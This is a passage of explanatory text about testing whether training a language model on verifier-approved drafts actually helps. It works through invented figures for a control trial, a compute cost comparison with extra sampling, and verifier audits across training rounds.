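The small model's verdicts may be no better than chance, since its range for t/f includes 1. The large model passes the audit easily, but its rise from 65 to 89 per cent is partly because the kept answers tend to be to easier questions, so the developers still need to run a trial.

For the trial, they generate drafts for 2,000 other questions and fine-tune one copy of the model on the drafts that pass. They fine-tune a second copy on the same number of drafts chosen at random. The second copy is a control, because training can teach a model the expected format or how to use the search tool, whatever the quality of the answers. They then test both copies on 1,000 held-out questions, with each copy using search and giving one answer per question.

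| Accuracy on held-out questions (invented) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 65% |
| Trained on random drafts | 27% | 67% |
| Trained on kept drafts | 27% | 73% |

Selection contributed 6 of the large model's 8-point gain and none of the small model's 2-point gain. Without the control, the small model's gain would have seemed to come from the loop.

The developers should also ask whether the same computation would help more if used for extra sampling. Suppose one searched draft takes 1 unit of computation and one check by the verifier takes 0.25. The large model's trial uses 16,000 drafts, which require 20,000 units including checks, and fine-tuning takes another 10,000. After fine-tuning, the model is right 73 per cent of the time with one unchecked draft.

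Suppose the untrained large model also reaches 73 per cent when it writes two drafts and the verifier chooses between them. (Independent drafts would give about 81 per cent, but real drafts share errors.) That costs 2.5 units per question instead of 1, so training saves 1.5 units each time and pays for itself after

30,000 / 1.5 = 20,000 questions

Training the model is the better use of computation for a developer who expects to answer a million questions. For a few thousand, it is better to sample several drafts from the original model. The trained model can also write several drafts, so a fuller comparison would give both models the same amount of computation per question.

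The large model has passed the test for one useful round. The developers then audit 400 new drafts from the trained model to see whether a second round is likely to help. Suppose 292 are right and the verifier still passes 90 per cent of them, but it now also passes 54 of the 108 wrong ones. The ratio t/f has fallen from 4.5 to 1.8, and only 83 per cent of the kept answers are right. The next training set would be worse than the first, so the developers should improve the verifier before continuing.

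The small model may still be usable. If at least one of its eight drafts is right on 55 per cent of the questions, the model produces right answers but the verifier does not separate them well from wrong ones. A verifier that passed 90 per cent of right drafts and 10 per cent of wrong ones would raise the share of kept answers that are right from 29 to 75 per cent, with no change to the model. But if only 30 per cent of the questions had a right draft, even a perfect verifier would leave 70 per cent of the questions with nothing to train on. The developers would then do better to improve the search tool or start with examples from a stronger model.
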